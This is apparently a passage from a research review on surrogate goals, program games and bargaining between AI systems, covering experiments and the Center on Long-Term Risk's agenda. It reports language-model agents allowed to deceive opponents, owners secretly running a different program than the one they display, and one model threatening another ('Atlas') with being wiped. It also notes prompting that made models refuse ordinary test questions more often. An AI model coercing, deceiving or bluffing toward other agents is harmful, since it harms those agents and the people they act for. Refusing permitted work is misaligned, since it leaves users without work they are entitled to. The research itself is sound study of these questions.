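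A surrogate goal should also not change the rest of the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning and the three-step method left responses to ordinary threats essentially unchanged, while simple prompting altered them. Oesterheld and colleagues also tested pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, to see whether models had started giving in to anything that looked like a threat. Fine-tuning and the three-step method did well on these, while simple prompting gave inconsistent results.

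In another 1,216 scenarios, nobody had made a threat, but the model had a chance to stop money from burning. A model that had taken the surrogate goal too literally might campaign against an art installation that burns banknotes. The table gives the approximate change in behaviour.

| Method | Change in the absence of a threat |
|---|---|
| Three steps | 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Simple prompting, with written reasoning | a little over 5% |
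| Fine-tuning | about 9% |
| Simple prompting, without written reasoning | over 10% |

Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Simple prompting made Claude 3 Opus much worse at some of these tests, mostly because the model refused to answer more often. It didn't affect GPT-4's scores on them, but it made GPT-4 refuse far more often when asked whether it agreed with various statements about values and personality. Simple prompting also lowered a few models' scores on a test of truthfulness. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall because it had the fewest side effects.

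Part of this evidence comes from old models. All the fine-tuning used GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and the other models the paper discusses by name, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were more than two years old when the paper appeared. GPT-3.5 also refused to rewrite so many threats that its three-step results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Newer models may follow a simple prompt more accurately, so the gap between the methods could be smaller now.

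Before the test, Oesterheld and colleagues also had to write longer instructions to correct two tendencies in how the models ordinarily responded to threats. Some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made a surrogate goal trivial to implement. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The results therefore show that a model can treat two threats alike, but not that its response to either is sensible.

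No threatener took part in the experiment, so it did not test whether one would believe in the surrogate goal or choose the harmless threat. The model could only give in or refuse. A real target might instead respond to negative advertisements with its own campaign, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. A real threat might also draw in a third party whom the surrogate would not affect. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests measure how much other agents can extract with each type of threat.

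## Why this matters for conflict between AI systems, and what has been measured

Researchers apply program games to AI systems because software can come closer than people to showing a rival the exact rule it will decide by and making itself unable to depart from that rule. People can't do either, and how close software can come is disputed. Experiments so far have tested only parts of this comparison between people and software.

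### Why AI systems may come closer to the program game

An AI system's behaviour depends on files that its owner can copy, publish or give to a counterpart. Anyone with a copy can test offers and threats on it before the real negotiation, as the simulating players do in the games of Kovařík and colleagues. Unlike a human negotiator, a fresh copy of the system would not remember these rehearsals.

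Owners can also build systems that keep commitments. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni gives the example of an AI system that deploys subagents bound to instructions others can audit. Such a subagent is much like a submitted program, because others can read its instructions and it has no authority to depart from them. Miller and colleagues suggested that a system might also change its own goals so that breaking a commitment would no longer serve them.

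AI agents also act for people or companies, who choose a policy before any offer or threat arrives. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner mention agents that hold the keys to a bank account, negotiate supply contracts or decide on refunds. The owners of such agents have good reason not to make them simply generous. An agent in charge of someone's savings shouldn't give them away, and a contract negotiator shouldn't split the difference if it could get a better deal. An owner who uses one policy in thousands of negotiations may also accept losing some of them, for example by having the agent refuse every threat.

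Kokotajlo expects more threats among advanced AI systems than in human society for three reasons: AI systems could easily make binding commitments, reputation is a weak restraint when stakes are very high, and developers might build the consequentialist agents he calls bullies and cowards. These arguments are about systems that don't exist yet, and the ability to make binding commitments would also help AI systems cooperate.

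### Checking which program will run

Tennenholtz's model relies on one computer that runs exactly the programs it receives. Two companies whose AI systems negotiate with each other have no such computer. If one sends the other a file of code or weights (the numbers that determine what a neural network does), the recipient can study the file but can't tell from it alone whether the sender will run it and act on its output. A chip that signed a record of the software it had loaded would help, but the recipient would have to trust whoever made and controlled the chip.

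This doubt weakens both cooperation and threats. Suppose an owner in the prisoner's dilemma can display the copy-matching program but secretly run one that always defects. A player who thinks the displayed program is genuine with probability v gets 3v on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperating is better if v is above 1/3. But a cheat gets 5 from a cooperator instead of 3, so owners have reason to cheat until nobody believes the display.

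In the threat game, a target does better by paying if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the threatener is really running the program it displays. Secretly running a harmless program instead saves the threatener 1 unit whenever the target refuses, so the threatener has a reason to bluff. Better verification would make both promises and threats more credible.

Even a genuine file can reveal little, because it is very hard to prove anything about a large neural network. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner contrast opaque weights with ordinary code, which people can inspect, test and sometimes formally verify. A neural network could therefore write a short program to act for it, but the commitment would cover only what the program controls. For example, a program that fixes the network's offer doesn't stop the network from making a threat in a separate message.

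Some arrangements require evidence about what a program would have done in other circumstances. With renegotiation programs, for example, each owner wants to know that the other hasn't chosen a bolder default because renegotiation offers protection. DiGiovanni notes that the theory assumes agents can check precisely how each other's commitments would have responded to different commitments. If an agent can't check this, it may fear that the other will exploit its offer to soften a clash.

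DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals might need less evidence. If an owner gave an AI system a surrogate goal and delegated the whole negotiation to it, counterparts might only have to verify the change of goal. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's token games don't require players to inspect code, but they work only if someone can punish broken promises.

### Whether capable systems would settle anyway

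Conflict wastes resources, so capable agents have a strong incentive to find a deal. DiGiovanni agrees that advanced AI systems will probably adopt safe Pareto improvements without special effort by people. He worries about the cases where they don't, because those conflicts could be catastrophic. An early system, or a person supervising it, might make a crude commitment that rules out better arrangements later. He is also unsure whether general progress in AI will produce careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining.

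Sauerberg and Oesterheld give efficient methods for finding safe Pareto improvements in some cases, but prove that in others it is computationally hard to decide whether one exists.

Unlike players in a program game, most AI agents today exchange messages without seeing each other's code, and nothing forces them to do what they say. Their threats are no more credible than a responder's announcement in the ordinary ultimatum game that it will reject low offers. Experiments under these conditions can show how a model tends to behave, but not how it would use commitments that others could read and rely on.

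### What the experiments allowed players to do

Three recent studies differ in how closely they resemble a program game.

| Players | Games | Can a player's behaviour depend on the other's code or parameters? |
|---|---|---|
| Programs written by a language model | Repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game | Yes, on the code |
| 25 language models choosing their own moves | 38 games, including Chicken and a bargaining game | No |
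| Simulated learners | Two prisoner's dilemmas, Chicken and the stag hunt | Yes, on the parameters |

Only the first row involves both language models and conditional code, and its games don't include Chicken or bargaining. The second row covers those games, but only in ordinary play.

### Language models that write programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested how well language models understand strategic code. They collected 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked the models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They removed the comments and disguised the names of the strategies, and the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. When they also replaced all the other names in the code with meaningless strings, it was still right 84% of the time. The models did significantly worse on programs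 that randomise.

A similar error rate would hurt a driver's results in Chicken. Against a program that always dares, a driver who misread it as "always swerve" 12% of the time, and made the best reply to what they thought they had read, would average −0.2. A driver who always swerved would get 1. The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each program received the other's source code and played ten rounds. The agents could look at the previous programs and results before writing new ones. Each pairing went through ten of these cycles, and the researchers repeated the whole process ten times.

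Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group was allowed to deceive whenever it helped. The agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point by collecting a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the other player takes one.

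The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and the cooperative agents lost a moderate number of points to the other two types. The researchers also calculated how populations would change if the more successful types spread. Payoff maximisers took over in the Coin Game, but in the prisoner's dilemma either a cooperative or a deceptive population could be stable. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the prisoner's dilemma because strategies like tit for tat are easy to write as programs.

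The programs used each other's code most in the first cycle and much less later. The agents still adapted to their opponents, but mostly by rewriting their programs between cycles. A language model judge classified only 9.9% of the later programs as developed independently. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple rules that responded to the opponent's past moves instead of its code.

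The study shows that a language model can write programs that read other programs, but the model relied on this less when it could learn from repeated play. A program that its author can rewrite after ten rounds is a much weaker commitment than one submitted for a single decisive encounter. The agents had perfect access to the code, and the study did not test any formal method of verifying it.

### Language models that play directly

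Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers. The games included Chicken, a version of Chicken with a worse crash, and the Nash demand game, in which two players each demand a share of 100 tokens. If the demands add up to 100 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing.

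The models received the rules and earlier moves as text. Most games lasted ten rounds. Sixteen models, mainly cheaper ones, played every game against each other and against themselves. Nine more-advanced models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent.

In Chicken, 20 of the 25 models chose the risky action less than 9% of the time. If two such models chose independently, they would crash in fewer than one round in 100. But a bold opponent would benefit from their caution, because with the payoffs used here, daring against such a model earns at least 3.74 on average, while swerving earns at most 3. Affonso combines both versions of Chicken into one measure, so the results don't show whether a worse crash made the models more careful.

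When the models bargained with each other, their average demands ranged from 32% to 51% of the total. Two players who each asked for 32% would leave 36% unclaimed, while two who each asked for 51% would get nothing because their demands would exceed the total. Someone who knew that a model would ask for 32% could safely demand 68%. A player could therefore profit from submitting a fixed demand against a model with predictable habits, even if the model never read any code.

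The models differed much more in the ten games that tested cooperation. GPT-5 Nano chose the cooperative action 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 chose it 71.5% of the time. Their different sets of opponents don't explain the gap, because after an opponent had cooperated, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 2% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time.

A model's willingness to cooperate did not predict how much it demanded in bargaining, so results from the prisoner's dilemma are a poor guide to how a model will bargain. They are also weak evidence of whether it would carry out a threat that lowers its own payoff. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated only 4.5% of the time after an opponent had defected, but retaliating in this way did not lower its payoff in that round.

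Cooperation also changed sharply between generations of models, rising from 8% to 57% across Google's Flash models and falling from 50% to 1.5% across OpenAI's smaller ones. A counterpart that has studied one version of a model may therefore be badly wrong about the next. Developers have released newer models since the study, so its figures may be out of date.

The estimates for the advanced models are imprecise because they rest on few trials. The paper also gives inconsistent trial counts, reporting 51,906 in total but 54,560 for the cheaper models alone.

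### Learners that can see each other's parameters

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, studied simulated players that respond to each other's parameters instead of reading code. In the simplest version, each player has one parameter, and the probability that player 1 cooperates is

p₁ = σ(θ₁ + γθ₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two players' parameters, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The coupling, γ, measures how strongly a player responds to the other's parameter, and if it is 0, the players ignore each other. Each player repeatedly adjusts its parameter in the direction that raises its own payoff.

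If both players start with even odds of cooperating, they move towards cooperation when γ is above the threshold

γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S)

R is the payoff from mutual cooperation, P from mutual defection, T from defecting against a cooperator, and S from cooperating against a defector. The threshold is 3/7 in the prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, where swerving counts as cooperating, Todorov and colleagues get 1/7 because they set the payoff from a crash at 0. With the −9 used here, the threshold is −1/2. At even odds, a crash is then so likely and so bad that even drivers who ignore each other start to swerve more.

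Getting all the way to mutual swerving requires a stronger response. Near that outcome, a driver who becomes slightly bolder gains 2 each time they dare and the other swerves, but loses 2 each time the other responds by daring while they swerve. Boldness is therefore unprofitable only if the other driver's response is at least as large as the original change, which means a coupling of at least 1. The equivalent for the prisoner's dilemma is 2/3.

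Todorov and colleagues simulated four games, each from 20 random starting points, and the results closely matched the predicted thresholds. In another experiment, the players also learned how strongly to respond to each other's parameters. They reached high combined payoffs when they started with a strong response, but not reliably when they started with none. Seeing each other's parameters was therefore not enough for these learners to discover cooperation reliably.

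The coupling in the simple model makes each player imitate the other, so each becomes more cooperative when the other does. It doesn't let a player demand a payment or do harm after a refusal, so these results are about whether transparency can support cooperation, not whether it encourages extortion.

### Threats between models

None of these three studies tested one agent's threats against another, and neither did the experiment with surrogate goals.

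Ozerov comments on an experiment in which one model puts increasing pressure on another, called Atlas, to perform a task. The pressure includes the prospect of Atlas being wiped, although the coercing model apparently had no tool for wiping it. Ozerov would like to add that tool and measure how often the model uses it. Some models might never carry out their threats, and others might wipe Atlas without threatening it first. Ozerov would also check whether the coercing model tells new copies of Atlas what happened to the old one, which could make its next threat more credible.

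The wording of a message may not be enough to identify a threat. Ozerov points out that if the coercing model believes someone else will wipe Atlas for failing at the task, it may be trying to help Atlas by urging it to do the task. The test would have to vary who controls the harm, or it could count warnings as extortion.

### The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda

In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AI systems, published DiGiovanni's agenda. The agenda focuses on safe Pareto improvements because agents can benefit from them without agreeing on what is fair. In one example, two agents bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a possible historical precedent.

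Rules made for other reasons might prevent agents from using such arrangements. Suppose developers forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval, as a precaution against dangerous behaviour. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult a human.

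The agenda also revisits parts of the theory of renegotiation. DiGiovanni now thinks that the program meant to guarantee each player a minimum payoff needs reworking, because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which opponents could exploit. The theory also implicitly assumed that owners choose their demands using detailed information about each other. If owners considered only whether an opponent used safe improvements, they might bargain harder against everyone who did.

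Counterparts may therefore refuse to take part unless they know that doing so won't encourage higher demands. DiGiovanni offers two possible conditions:

- **Participation independence.** The agent makes the same demand whether or not the counterpart takes part.
- **Foreknowledge independence.** The agent makes the demand it would have made if it had known beforehand that the counterpart would not take part.

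An agent that demands 60% from every counterpart satisfies participation independence. But it violates foreknowledge independence if it would have demanded only 50% from a counterpart it knew would not take part. It has raised its demand because it expects a clash to be less harmful. A counterpart that doesn't take part then faces both the higher demand and the full harm of a clash.

This distinction could affect when developers should introduce surrogate goals. An AI system that already has a surrogate goal cares about the threats its demands may provoke, so it has reason not to inflate its demands. If it sets its demands first, knowing that threats will later be aimed at something it doesn't care about, it has less reason to limit them. DiGiovanni leaves open whether foreknowledge independence is necessary.

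### Tests for behaviour that blocks safe improvements

The Center plans to test whether current language models make mistakes that could prevent them or their successors from using safe Pareto improvements. The tests look for models that:

- endorse commitments that could rule out such improvements, including when a user asks for them
- fail to suggest an improvement when one is clearly advisable
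- misidentify safe improvements after receiving a definition
- reject an improvement because of confused reasoning about other parties' incentives
- express too much confidence about questions that experts still dispute
- make a high-stakes commitment without investigating such options, despite having the time and tools to do so.

The tests would start with conversations, then move to negotiations between agents that delegate to subagents, and later to more elaborate simulated environments such as Welfare Diplomacy. The researchers also want to see whether giving a model explanatory material about safe improvements corrects its mistakes. They plan to focus on clear errors, partly because broader attempts to change how models bargain could do harm.

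The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief report on the first tests of models' willingness to make commitments that unwisely rule out safe improvements. It gives no figures and says that a staff shortage is holding back the work. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, describes how to continue the tests and what should count as an unambiguous mistake.

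The agenda assesses current models only informally. By that assessment, they are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with substantial background material. DiGiovanni expects that clear mistakes may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and he is unsure how well results from current models will apply to future ones.
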